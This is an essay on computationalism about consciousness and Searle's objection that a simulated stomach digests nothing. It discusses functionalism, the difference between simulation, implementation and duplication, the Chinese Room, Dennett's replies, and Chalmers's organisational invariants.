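# Can a Computed Digestion Be Real Digestion? Computationalism about Consciousness and the Simulated-Stomach Objection

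## Computationalism about consciousness and what it means to simulate something

Computationalism about consciousness, also commonly called computational functionalism, is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for being conscious. If the view is true, anything that runs the right program has experiences, whether it runs in neurons, in silicon or in something nobody has built yet. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant framework of recent decades but says its foundations now look less secure. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) counts it as mainstream in the philosophy of mind but "certainly not the consensus".

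The simulated-stomach objection, which goes back to the philosopher John Searle, is that a computer model of a stomach digests nothing, so nobody should expect a computer model of a brain to be conscious. Some defenders of computationalism answer that consciousness differs from digestion in the relevant way. A more radical answer is that a real stomach is itself a computation, so it does not differ in kind from the simulated one. Much of this dispute depends on what "computation" and "simulated" mean, and people who use these words loosely may not find out what they disagree about.

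### A claim about feeling

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines computationalism as the claim that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* defines it more strongly, as the claim that the right computations are both necessary and sufficient. Only the stronger claim implies that a creature that computed nothing could not feel anything. The stomach objection challenges sufficiency, which is part of both definitions, so the weaker claim is at stake here.

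Particular theories, rather than computationalism itself, specify which computation makes a system conscious. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for access to a central hub, which then broadcasts it to many specialised processes. A computationalist can reject this theory and wait for a better one, and can also deny that a spreadsheet feels anything.

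"Conscious" here means what the philosopher Thomas Nagel meant by it: there is something it is like to be the system. It probably feels like something to be a bat and probably feels like nothing to be a stone. Intelligence, as Seth uses the word, concerns what a system can do, such as reaching goals in many different environments. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to feeling. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain as everyone does but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or admit to it. A machine, conversely, might produce all the behaviour without any feeling. So even if a brain simulation talked exactly like its original, that would not establish whether it was conscious.

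### From functional states to computations

Computationalism descends from functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. A heart is whatever pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium, and functionalists want to say something similar about pain.

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, put the idea in terms of machines. A machine table gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of internal state and input. The table for a coin-operated turnstile is very small. A coin unlocks the turnstile when it is locked, and a push when it is unlocked lets one person through and locks it again. The table does not specify whether a spring or an electromagnet holds the bar. It defines "locked" only as the state that a coin changes to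 "unlocked". Putnam hypothesized that being in pain is a state of this sort, belonging to a whole organism with a far larger table, one that includes something like preferences, a capacity to learn, and sensors whose damage signals rank very low among those preferences.

Putnam's main argument was against the rival view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. For that view to be true, there must be one such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, that would occur in any extraterrestrial capable of pain, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of it. The same must hold for every other psychological state. If even one, such as hunger, has a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals, the theory fails. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a difference exists. He granted that it was not certain, because octopus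 and mammalian eyes evolved separately yet are nearly identical in structure, and evolution might conceivably have done the same with pain.

If he is right, pain is not one particular kind of brain state. But this doesn't show that a computation is enough for pain, because the argument considers only living animals with living nerve cells, such as the octopus and the mammal. Extending it to silicon takes a further premise.

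Computationalism is the thesis that the roles that matter for consciousness are computational. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, complain that writers constantly confuse this thesis with functionalism, which is broader. A functionalist may hold that the role of pain includes affecting hormones and bodily regulation, and that processing data is not the same as doing this. Seth lists digestion, blood circulation and metabolism as functions that necessarily involve particular materials. So a functionalist can agree that a stomach is whatever does a certain job, and add that the job is breaking down food, which no program does. Functionalism by itself does not settle whether the brain is like the stomach in this respect.

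### Steel, flint and water

Multiple realisability is the claim that the same kind of thing can occur in more than one kind of material. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that the material makes no difference as long as the organisation stays the same.

Knives are multiply realisable, but only in materials of the right sort. A knife can be made of steel or flint, but not of water, which cannot hold an edge. Water also cannot keep the organisation of a knife, but a material that can keep it may still be unsuitable. A jelly knife could have a blade, an edge and a handle in the right places, but it could not cut bread because a knife also needs hardness, which comes from the material.

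Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, writing on The Brains Blog, point out that Morse code, however, can be carried by any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses, even water in long and short spurts. They call this medium independence. Vehicles for people, by contrast, can use many mechanisms but always have to move the same cargo. Medium independence implies multiple realisability, but not the reverse. Anderson and Piccinini take every computation to be medium-independent, though each actual machine is tied to its own materials.

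It is easy to slip from the weaker claim to the stronger one. According to the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), some philosophers have claimed that virtually unlimited kinds of thing could have minds. The example of the octopus does not support that claim. Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility", meaning that conscious states could occur in some non-biological materials without occurring in all of them. Computationalism implies at least this much for any materials that can carry the right computation. Its defenders therefore need evidence that minds are like messages in Morse code, and evidence that minds are like knives will not help them.

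### Four relations a weather computer can stand in

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes four relations that the stomach objection tends to conflate: simulation, implementation, realisation and duplication. A weather model can illustrate all four.

A forecasting computer stores a few numbers for each cell of a grid over the Atlantic and repeatedly calculates new numbers from the old. Forecasters read one number as pressure, another as temperature and another as wind speed, and on that reading the machine simulates a storm. Simulation is therefore a relation between a machine, a target and a way of reading the machine's states as standing for the target, which people choose for their own purposes. If everyone forgot how to read the numbers, the machine would run as before, but its numbers would no longer stand for a storm.

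It follows that a process can be simulated on a computer without itself being a computation. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, remarks that nearly every science now has a computational branch, and that scientists who simulate galaxies or the erosion of rock do not explain these things as performing computations. Scientists do explain nervous systems that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) draws the same line between modelling a river on a computer and the river being a computer. (Pancomputationalists, who hold that every physical system computes, would dispute where the line falls.) So even a perfect simulation of a brain would not be enough to show that the simulation has mental states. Chandaria and colleagues list three things the computationalist needs when arguing from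 simulation: that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, that a machine we could build can run them, and that running them preserves the organisation on which mental states depend. A working simulation would be excellent evidence for the first two, but the stomach objection is about the third.

Implementation is a relation between a machine and an abstract computation. The forecasting computer implements its program when its physical states correspond to the program's states and change as the program requires. This correspondence must also hold for inputs the machine never received. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a device that outputs 9 for 3 times 3 on one occasion. The device has not thereby implemented multiplication, which requires the right answer for every pair of numbers. Similarly, a video of yesterday's forecast maps shows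 the same maps as the computer in the same order, but it does not implement the forecasting program. If the pressure readings from Ireland had been lower, the computer would have forecast a different path for the storm, while the video would still show the same maps. Without some such condition, almost any object would count as running almost any program, a difficulty that Searle emphasized.

What the computer implements is the forecasting program. It does not implement the storm, unless the storm is itself a computation.

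Realisation, in Kanai and Ma's sense, also requires that the states in the correspondence belong to the machine. Each must be a real difference inside it that affects what happens next. The forecasting computer meets this requirement, because changing the stored pressure in one grid cell changes the winds in neighbouring cells a few steps later. An observer might also use a codebook to group the scattered states of some other object so that they track the forecasting program. Even if the coding kept working across the relevant inputs, the groupings would be the observer's, and disturbing the object would not make the coded "pressure" behave like pressure in the model.

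Kanai and Ma use a device with two bits, $x$ and $y$, an input $u$ and an output equal to $x$ to examine how much of the inside has to match. At every step, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, while $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of the old $x$ and the input was 1, and 0 otherwise. One machine has a register for each bit and applies this rule. Another is a table that stores the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs. Nobody can tell the two apart from outside. But setting $y$ to 1 in the first machine makes its next output 1, whereas an ordinary table has no part that plays the role of $y$. Kanai and Ma want the comparison between a brain and a machine to include such internal differences because they matter in many theories of consciousness. They leave open whether this particular sort of difference matters to consciousness.

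Duplicating something means reproducing its relevant physical constitution as well as its organisation. Duplicating a storm, for example, requires moist air. A laboratory chamber in which vapour condenses into droplets duplicates a small part of what happens in a cloud, and the droplets will wet a hand placed inside.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational, a system must realise the relevant organisation to be conscious. Simulating that organisation is not enough, and duplicating the brain is not necessary. They acknowledge that this depends on computationalism being true. A biological naturalist, who holds that consciousness depends on specific causal powers of living brains or bodies, will answer that it requires some degree of duplication, which a digital brain lacks. The definitions of simulation, duplication and realisation cannot settle this disagreement, but they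 make it harder to argue that a machine is not conscious because it only simulates a brain, since such a machine may or may not also realise the organisation that matters.

### Many states counted as one

Every model leaves things out. One way to do this is coarse-graining, which means redescribing a system by grouping many detailed states into one less detailed state. For example, three molecules might share three indivisible units of energy. One molecule may have all three units (three ways), one may have two and another may have one (six ways), or each may have one (one way). The average energy is one unit per molecule in all ten of these detailed states. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules' motion, so a description in terms of temperature treats the ten states as the same. A real gas has far too many detailed states at a single temperature to list.

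The state of every molecule determines the temperature, but many different molecular states share the same temperature. Computing systems can be grouped in a similar way. A laptop and a person using index cards can sort a list of names by the same procedure, and a description that mentions only the procedure counts them as alike. Chandaria and colleagues restate computationalism in these terms. On this view, the grouping that matters for consciousness puts together all systems running the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, and any finer differences between them don't affect experience. Biological naturalists think this grouping leaves out something that consciousness needs.

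How much detail a model needs is an empirical question. For some systems, a coarse description is enough to predict later states at the same level of detail. An engineer can work out how the pressure in a cylinder responds to a piston without following a single molecule, and designers build computers so that the stored digits determine the next digits whatever the individual electrons do. Seth warns against assuming that brains are like this, because nothing about evolution required the levels to be kept separate. If the next firing pattern in a brain depends on chemistry that the coarse description omits, a model at that level will make wrong predictions, and the modeller will have to add some of the chemistry. That alone would not refute computationalism, since chemistry can be computed too, but the right computation would be much more detailed, and the reasons for thinking that the material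 doesn't matter would be weaker.

Forecasting the weather on a computer involves two coarse descriptions. One summarizes a large volume of air as a single pressure, and the other summarizes many electrons in the computer as a single stored digit. The forecast is good to the extent that the stored numbers change in step with the pressures. The air and the computer can differ in anything these descriptions leave out. For example, the air is wet and the chip is dry. When a computer runs a model of a process, then, which properties of the process does the computer have?

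## Searle's pizza and the argument from digestion

Searle answered that the computer has the pattern of the process but lacks the physical powers that produce the process's effects. He defended this answer for about thirty years with different examples, and the later ones block replies that the earlier ones left open.

In the 1980 article that introduced his Chinese Room argument, Searle pointed out that nobody supposes a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm will drench anyone. He asked why anyone would then suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He also used examples from living things, noting that a simulation of lactation produces no milk and a simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar. These examples address the obvious objection that fires and storms are nothing like minds, which, so far as we know, belong only to living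 things.

Two years later, in an essay for The New York Review of Books, Searle repeated these examples and discussed thirst in more detail, because physiologists knew part of its mechanism. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the formation of angiotensin. Angiotensin acts on the brain's hypothalamus and sets off a series of neuron firings, which are a large part of the cause of thirst. A programmer could simulate the whole sequence on a PDP-10, a computer of the period, and have it print "Boy, am I thirsty!" Searle thought this would give nobody any reason to believe that the computer was thirsty.

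Searle allowed that the electricity in a PDP-10 might share some of the causal powers of the brain's electrochemistry. So he imagined running the program on a computer made of old beer cans, levers and windmills, in which cans bang into each other wherever neurons would fire. At the end a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. His target was what he called strong AI, the view that running the right program is all there is to having a mind. Someone who holds this view has to say that the cans must be thirsty if the program is the right one, not merely that they might be for some reason we haven't discovered.

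In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) added the pizza example. He granted that somebody could simulate the action of peptides such as angiotensin in the hypothalamus, accurately down to the last synapse. But one could also simulate petrol oxidising in a car engine or a stomach digesting pizza, and those programs would not move a car or digest a pizza. Searle saw no reason to treat the simulated brain differently.

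Searle made the same comparison using cocaine in a letter to The New York Review of Books, answering a review that the biologist John Maynard Smith had published there in March 1990. Cocaine interferes with the reabsorption of a neurotransmitter, norepinephrine, at certain synapses. One could model this as accurately as one liked by arranging beer cans in the pattern of the synapses and pelting them with ping-pong balls in the pattern of the norepinephrine. Searle wrote that no neurobiologist seriously believes the cans must then be feeling a cocaine high.

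In an interview, Almond (2009) asked Searle about a computer that simulates a scanned human brain at the level of molecules or even atoms. Searle replied that the level of detail makes no difference. A simulation of digestion could follow every sub-atomic particle involved, and it would still be silly to buy a pizza, stuff it into the computer and expect the machine to digest it. He also accepted that a machine with no mental life could, in principle, behave exactly like a human being. His objection, which he summed up as "simulation is not duplication", therefore doesn't depend on the models being too crude or behaving differently from people.

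This separates Searle from critics who think that models of the brain leave out too much chemistry. Their objection would weaken as the models improved, while his would apply just as much to a perfect model.

### The argument in four steps

In the 1990 article Searle numbered the axioms of his Chinese Room argument but left the pizza as an analogy. Written out as an argument, it needs something like these steps:

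1. A computer simulation of a stomach digests nothing, however detailed it is.
2. The reason is that digestion consists of particular physical changes in food, and a simulation can represent all of those changes without making any of them.
3. Consciousness resembles digestion in this respect: it depends on particular physical processes in the brain, and a simulation can represent all of those processes without producing what they produce.
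4. So a computer simulation of a brain is not thereby conscious, however detailed it is.

The argument against computationalism depends on the third premise. A computationalist can accept the first two, since computationalism is a theory of consciousness and implies nothing about pizza. But the third is very nearly the denial of computationalism. If consciousness depends only on the right computation, then a machine that carries it out has everything consciousness requires, whatever else it lacks. Asserting the third premise without further support therefore amounts to asserting that computationalism is false. The pizza example can't supply that support, because the comparison between consciousness and pizza is what needs supporting.

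What happens to the pizza is still worth describing, because the reason the first premise is so certain matters for the third.

### What happens to the pizza

The cheese on a pizza contains protein, which consists of long chains of amino acids joined by peptide bonds. Glands in the stomach wall secrete hydrochloric acid, which unfolds the chains and converts an inactive secretion into pepsin, an enzyme that cuts peptide bonds. Each cut uses one molecule of water, whose parts attach to the two new ends. Meanwhile, the stomach muscles churn the mixture and push it, a little at a time, into the small intestine, where enzymes from the pancreas cut the pieces smaller. The intestinal lining absorbs the amino acids and the shortest chains, and the blood carries the nutrients away.

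A very simple model can represent one part of this, the cutting of protein by an enzyme. Biochemists often use the following formula for the speed of such a reaction:

$$v = \frac{V_{max}\,S}{K_m + S}$$

Here $S$ is the concentration of protein and $v$ is the rate at which it disappears. $V_{max}$ is the fastest rate that the enzyme can reach when there is more protein than it can handle, and $K_m$ is the concentration at which the reaction goes at half that rate. Let $S$ start at 10 grams per litre, with $V_{max}$ at 0.5 grams per litre per minute and $K_m$ at 5 grams per litre. (The numbers are illustrative. They do not come from measurements of a stomach.)

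In the first minute the rate is $0.5 \times 10 / (5 + 10)$, or about 0.33. Subtracting this from 10 leaves 9.67. In the second minute the formula uses 9.67 instead of 10 and gives a very slightly lower rate, still about 0.33, which leaves 9.34. After seventeen steps the number falls below 5, so the model predicts that the stomach breaks down a little over half of the protein in seventeen minutes.

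In the computer that did this calculation, some memory cells went from a state that stood for 10 to a state that stood for 9.34 after two steps. The processor used some electricity and warmed up slightly. No peptide bond broke, because the machine contained no protein. Someone who did the same sums in pencil beside a slice of pizza would have put graphite on the paper without changing the pizza.

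This number stands for protein only because people interpret it that way, as with the numbers in the weather computer. Pharmacologists use a formula of the same form for the removal of alcohol from the blood, so the same run could equally be read as a prediction about a drinker.

Much better models exist. Rajat Mittal's group at Johns Hopkins University has built one that calculates how a liquid meal flows through a stomach whose walls contract in waves, while pepsin enters from part of the wall and breaks down the protein. In a 2022 study, Sharun Kuhar, Mittal and colleagues weakened the simulated contractions, as diabetes can weaken real ones, and calculated how this affected protein breakdown and stomach emptying. Doctors might learn things from this that they could never learn from two lines of arithmetic. But the model is better because it stores far more numbers and they follow a real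 stomach far more closely, and it still can't digest real food. Searle's simulation of every sub-atomic particle would add more numbers and follow the stomach even more closely, which is why he could be so confident that it wouldn't digest a pizza either.

### Machines that do digest

In the 1990s TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed a gastrointestinal model that can be fed food such as soup. A series of glass compartments with flexible inner walls takes the place of the stomach and small intestine. Warm water presses on the walls to mix the contents. Pumps add acid, enzymes and bile at the appropriate times, and membranes draw off the digested nutrients. Researchers use the machine to find out what the gut would do to a food or a medicine.

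The Belgian artist Wim Delvoye built another digesting machine, *Cloaca*, and first exhibited it in Antwerp in 2000. Its operators fed it proper meals, which passed through a row of vessels containing acids, enzymes and bacteria and came out as something close to human faeces.

Neither machine is a stomach or has living walls that secrete anything. But peptide bonds break in both, and a chemist who took samples along the way would find the protein chains getting shorter. The TNO model includes a computer that controls the pumps and the water pressure. If an engineer disconnected the pumps and ran the same control program, it would issue the same commands but digest nothing. So an artificial system can digest protein, but a simulated stomach doesn't because running the simulation breaks no peptide bonds, and building the computer out of biological tissue would not change that.

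Searle agreed. In his 1982 essay he wrote that a system with mental states "might use a different chemistry", so long as it could cause what the brain causes. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In his letter about Maynard Smith's review he pointed out that aeroplanes fly without feathers, though, like birds, they must be able to overcome gravity. On his view, a successful artificial brain would be like the TNO machine. It might contain no neurons, but it would do physically whatever neurons do to cause consciousness. Maynard Smith had thought Searle's view was that a computer cannot be conscious because it contains transistors rather than neurons, but in his reply in The New York Review of Books he conceded that this was wrong.

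Maynard Smith then asked what consciousness depends on, if it depends neither on the nature of the units nor on how they are arranged. Searle answered that it depends on certain causal powers, which neurobiologists have yet to identify. We know the corresponding powers of the stomach, such as acidifying food and cutting peptide bonds, so the engineers at TNO knew what to copy. An engineer told to copy the causal powers of the brain would have to copy everything or guess. The relevant power may be chemical, or it may be the power to pass signals around in a certain pattern, in which case a computer could have it too.

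### Is consciousness like digestion?

Searle had several reasons for thinking that it is. One was how specific the biology is. In the 1990 article, he wrote that, as far as anyone knows, particular neurons firing in particular arrangements cause every mental event, from thirst to thoughts about mathematics. This is good evidence that human thirst depends on the hormone angiotensin, but much weaker evidence that all thirst must depend on some such chemical. Particular voltages in particular circuits cause every move a chess computer makes, yet nobody infers that only those circuits could play chess. Angiotensin might matter to thirst only because it sets off the right pattern of activity, and something else might set off the same pattern in another creature.

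Another reason was that the alternative looked to him like dualism, the doctrine that the mind is something over and above the physical world. He told Almond that strong AI treats thinking as an abstract process that happens to run on machines, rather than as part of the biological world. He thought mental phenomena were as much a part of biology as digestion and the secretion of bile. But a computationalist can agree that every mind we know of is biological, because that doesn't settle which properties of a living brain make it conscious. Hearts are biological too, and a titanium one can still pump blood. A computationalist also doesn't have to believe in anything non-physical, since a program does nothing until a physical machine runs it.

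In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle places consciousness alongside digestion, growth and cell division as part of our ordinary biological history. He also insists that it has features other biological phenomena lack. The most important is subjectivity, by which he means that each person is related to his own pains in a way that nobody else is. These two claims are consistent, because consciousness can be like digestion in some ways and unlike it in others. Still, it's awkward for Searle to argue by analogy with digestion when he thinks consciousness has no close parallel.

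We are sure of the first premise, that a simulated stomach digests nothing, because we know what digestion is and can check the pizza. Searle admits that nobody knows how brain processes cause conscious states, and that finding out may take a revolution in neurobiology. We also can't check for consciousness as we can for digestion, since only the one who has a feeling has access to it, and by Searle's own account a machine's reports of feeling would settle nothing. The argument therefore draws a conclusion about a process we don't understand from one we do, and the two might differ in whether simulating the process is enough to produce it.

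Searle's examples work better against someone who argues that a computer must be conscious because it simulates a brain perfectly. That argument assumes that a perfect simulation of a process is an instance of it, and the pizza, milk and rainstorm examples each refute that assumption. The computationalist therefore needs a reason to think that consciousness, unlike digestion, comes with the computation. Searle says the PDP-10's printout gives us no reason to think it is thirsty, which is fair if this is what he means. But to give us a reason to believe that the computer isn't thirsty, he needs the third premise.

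### The Chinese Room

Another of his arguments, the Chinese Room, might supply it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more symbols, which he doesn't know are questions, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding Chinese.

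Searle sets this out as three axioms. Programs are formal, or syntactic, in that they operate on symbols purely by their shape. Minds have contents, or semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things. And syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which the room is supposed to demonstrate. Together these imply that no program is sufficient for a mind. He adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and concludes that anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, which it could not have just by running a program.

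The Chinese Room and the digestion argument are independent. If simulated stomachs did digest pizza, the man in the room would still not understand Chinese, and if following the rules did teach him Chinese, a simulated stomach would still digest nothing. Searle himself separated the two points when he gave Almond two principles, that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication. The Chinese Room would be the more powerful argument if it worked, because it would show that running a program can't be enough for a mind, whereas the digestion argument just assumes something like this about consciousness.

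Philosophers have long disputed whether the Chinese room argument works. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, in an open field. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still have no way to attach a meaning to any symbol. Defenders of the reply think that memorising the rules could create a second mind in the same head, whose understanding the man couldn't report. Searle told Almond that this second mind would be no better than the first at getting from symbols to meanings.

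The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle later described his conclusion as covering consciousness, which the original argument does not directly support. Someone might hold that a program can understand language without being conscious, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. The man in the room is conscious throughout, but he doesn't know what some symbols mean. Searle did offer a version about feeling in his 1982 essay, where he says that he could go through all the steps of the thirst program without feeling thirsty. He surely could, but that rules out thirst in the system only if any feeling in the system would have to be his, which the systems reply denies. So the Chinese Room could support the third premise only for someone who already rejects that reply and also accepts the step from meaning to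 feeling.

### Digesting a pizza and enjoying it

Searle's 1982 essay was a review of *The Mind's I*, an anthology edited by Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The book reprinted his 1980 article, "Minds, Brains, and Programs", with the editors' attempt to refute it. Dennett defended their attempt in a letter to The New York Review of Books, and part of the letter is about pizza.

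Dennett had claimed, in an earlier round, that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle had retorted that this was as implausible as insisting "I digest pizza; my stomach and my digestive tract don't". Dennett answered that "digest" was a nicely chosen verb, and that "eat" or "enjoy" would give a different result. He asked whether a stomach eats pizza, and which part of a person enjoys it. He thought it was futile to look for the part that does the enjoying, and that Searle made the same mistake in reverse when he denied understanding to a whole system because its parts had none. Searle replied that he had never argued that way. His point was that neither the man nor the whole system had any way to attach meanings to the symbols.

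This exchange is about whether understanding belongs to a person or to an organ. Neither man was discussing simulated stomachs at that point, and Dennett's remark is not, as it stands, an answer to the digestion argument. But the observation about verbs is useful for that argument too. "Digest" names something that happens to the pizza, so an untouched pizza proves that no digestion has taken place. "Enjoy" names something that happens in the eater, and a person can enjoy eating a pizza in a dream with no pizza in the room. The fact that nobody can feed a pizza to a computer is therefore decisive evidence against simulated digestion but no evidence against simulated enjoyment.

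This does not establish that a program could enjoy anything. The dreamer has a living brain, and Searle could say that enjoyment is a physical change in the brain, just as digestion is a physical change in food. He wrote something close to this in his reply to Dennett, where he said that mental states are real features of the brain, which neurons cause in roughly the way that the behaviour of molecules makes water liquid. If so, a simulation of the brain would lack enjoyment for the same reason that a simulation of water is not wet. With the verb changed, the third premise no longer looks obvious, but it may still be true.

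Dennett also argued more directly that a program can have real effects once a machine runs it and has the right connections to the world. A computer at an oil refinery controls the refinery rather than simulating control of it, just as the computer in the TNO machine controls the pumps. Dennett thought that the brain's work was control in this sense, and that an artificial brain with all the same powers of control would give its body a mind. Searle had conceded to him in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could, in principle, have those powers. Dennett therefore asked what extra causal powers the chip would lack, and where their physical effects would show up.

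Searle replied, correctly, that two systems can have the same outward effects but work on different principles inside. A steam locomotive and an electric locomotive, for example, can pull the same train at the same speed. But anyone can open up the locomotives and find a boiler in one and an electric motor in the other, whereas Searle could not say which difference between a brain and a chip mattered. Dennett assumed that having a mind is a matter of control, but a person lying still in the dark controls very little and can still be extremely thirsty. A program can actually control a refinery, and many would say a simulated calculator can actually add, but a program can only represent digestion. To use the pizza against a conscious computer, Searle needed an independent reason for classing thirst with digestion.

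## The simulated calculator and the properties a simulation keeps

Some simulated things are what they simulate. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a program that mimics the logic gates of a desktop calculator, the small circuits that combine signals standing for 0 and 1. If someone types 2 + 2 into the simulated calculator, it displays 4. The program has done the sum, whereas a weather model only describes rain. So it is false that a simulated X is never an X, and Searle can't use that rule to draw a conclusion about minds from his pizza example. His slogan that simulation is not duplication is true only if it means that simulating a thing doesn't always duplicate it.

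### Adding 2 and 2 with simulated gates

In binary, 2 is written as 10. To add 10 and 10, a circuit works through the columns from the right. The right-hand column has two 0s, which give 0 with nothing to carry. The left-hand column has two 1s. One gate there outputs 1 only if exactly one of its inputs is 1, so it outputs 0. Another outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it outputs 1, which is carried to the front. The result is 100, which is 4.

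In the calculator's chip, each of these digits is a voltage on a wire. The program keeps a stored number for every wire and applies each gate's rule to the stored numbers, so it ends up with 100 in memory where the chip has 100 on its wires. It would also get 100 for 3 + 1, and the right answer for any other pair of numbers the chip can handle. It therefore implements addition just as the chip does.

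Larry Hauser described a similar case in a 1991 talk, which appears in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* He called his pocket calculator Cal and imagined programming his laptop, Sparky, to compute the same functions as Cal by the same procedures. He thought it would be odd to say that only one of them calculates.

Sparky can add like Cal, the pocket calculator, but it doesn't have Cal's size or fragility. It is still too big for a pocket, and simulating a fall onto a stone floor wouldn't crack any plastic. So it is more useful to ask which of a thing's properties a simulation keeps than to ask whether a simulated thing is real.

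### A chess game, a proof, some money, a curry and a storm

Suppose a program simulates two people playing chess on a wooden board, and it tracks the position and the legal moves. If it reaches a position where one king is under attack and has no legal escape, that position is checkmate, because checkmate depends only on the arrangement of the pieces and the rules. This is also why people can play by post without sharing a board. But a statistician might simulate a tournament by giving each player a rating and drawing the results at random, with odds that depend on the ratings. This also simulates chess games, but there is no chess in it because it contains no moves. The properties a simulation keeps therefore depend on what the programmer chose to model.

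The same goes for a proof. A simulated mathematician might write on a simulated blackboard that two even numbers always have an even sum, because $2a + 2b = 2(a + b)$. That is a proof, since being a proof depends on whether each line follows from what came before, and it would convince a reader as well as one written in chalk. A simulation that tracked only the mathematician's pulse would contain no proof. The proof on the simulated blackboard would still be a proof even if the simulated mathematician didn't understand it, because understanding is a property of the mathematician and not of the proof.

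Chandaria and colleagues count digitised currency as real currency, and most money today does consist of entries in banks' computers. But the program isn't enough to make it money. An economics teacher could run a copy of a bank's software on a copy of its ledger, with the same balances and transfers, and nobody could buy bread with the result, because the bank has promised to honour only the original ledger. Money can move from paper to silicon and remain money, but it also depends on institutions outside the machine, so it is a less clear example than the calculator.

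Their example of something a simulation loses is a tikka masala. A good model could predict how fast the chicken cooks and when the sauce will burn, but it would produce nothing to eat. A cook can store the recipe on a computer, though, because a recipe is only a set of instructions.

A simulated storm has no wind or water, so it is like the curry in most respects. But a weather model can really be sensitive to small differences in its starting state, as the atmosphere is. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather model from the printed value 0.506 instead of the 0.506127 the computer had previously held, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Simulated storms and simulated calculators therefore both keep some properties of the original and lose others.

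### Organisational invariants

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a general account of which properties a simulation can keep. He treats a computation as an abstract description of a system's causal organisation. The description specifies the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the states of the others. He calls this pattern of interaction among the parts the system's causal topology.

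An organisational invariant is a property that a system keeps under any change that preserves its causal topology. For Chalmers, these changes include moving the system, stretching or shrinking it, and replacing a small part with one that does the same local job. An engineer could also replace a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one, as long as the parts still depended on each other in the same way.

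Most properties fail this test. Flying fails because an aeroplane can have the same causal topology on the ground as in the air. Being a tube of toothpaste fails because someone could replace the toothpaste with peanut butter without changing the pattern of interaction. Chalmers says that if someone gradually replaced the parts involved in digestion with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the system would eventually stop breaking down food and extracting energy.

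This last example depends on which parts become metal. The Dutch gut machine has glass where a person has a stomach wall, and it still digests soup. Replacing the food with metal would stop digestion, and so would replacing the acid and enzymes, unless something else did their chemical work. A metal token could stand in for a protein chain in the pattern of interaction, and another token could "cut" it according to the right rule, but this would not produce any amino acids. In an adder, any part will do if it passes on the right signals at the right times.

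Chalmers also considers the complaint that his account makes computation trivial, since even digestion would be a computation. He grants that every case of digestion implements some computation, because every physical system does. But he says that implementing this computation isn't what makes it digestion, since his SPARC workstation, a desktop computer, could implement the same one without digesting anything. So pointing out that stomachs compute too doesn't answer Searle. Anyone who says that something thinks because it computes must claim that anything implementing the same computation would also think, and nobody believes the corresponding claim about digestion.

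Chalmers then answers the objection that a computer model of a mind is just a simulation. A running model is a physical system with its own causes and effects. If it shares its target's causal topology, it replicates the target's organisational invariants, which are the properties that depend only on that topology, and merely simulates the rest. A hurricane model can't be a hurricane, because wind and air are part of what "hurricane" means.

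### The criterion in symbols

Chandaria and colleagues reach much the same criterion using coarse-graining. They describe a simulation as extracting the mathematical relationships in a process and discarding the material. A simulation therefore preserves whatever depends only on the algorithm, or on something coarser such as the relation between inputs and outputs, but it can lose anything that depends on finer physical details.

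To put this in symbols, let $s$ be the full physical state of a system, including how it would respond to other inputs. The system may be a stomach, a chip or a laptop. Let $g(s)$ be the algorithmic state that $s$ realises. Many different physical states have the same $g(s)$, and a simulation that preserves $g$ puts the computer in a state with the same $g$ as the original. Such a simulation is guaranteed to keep a property $P$ exactly when $P$ depends on $s$ only through $g(s)$:

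$$\text{if } g(s) = g(s'), \text{ then } P(s) = P(s').$$

The first example is a calculator adding 2 + 2, simulated on a laptop. Let $s$ be the state of the calculator's chip, with 3.1 volts on one wire, 0.2 on another and so on, and let $s'$ be the state of the laptop's memory. The binary digits read from both are the same, with 10 and 10 as the inputs and 100 as the output. Say that a machine has property $P$ if its output is the sum of its inputs. Checking for $P$ requires only the digits, and 3.3 volts in place of 3.1 would make no difference. So $P$ depends on $s$ only through $g(s)$, the digits read from the chip, and the simulation keeps $P$.

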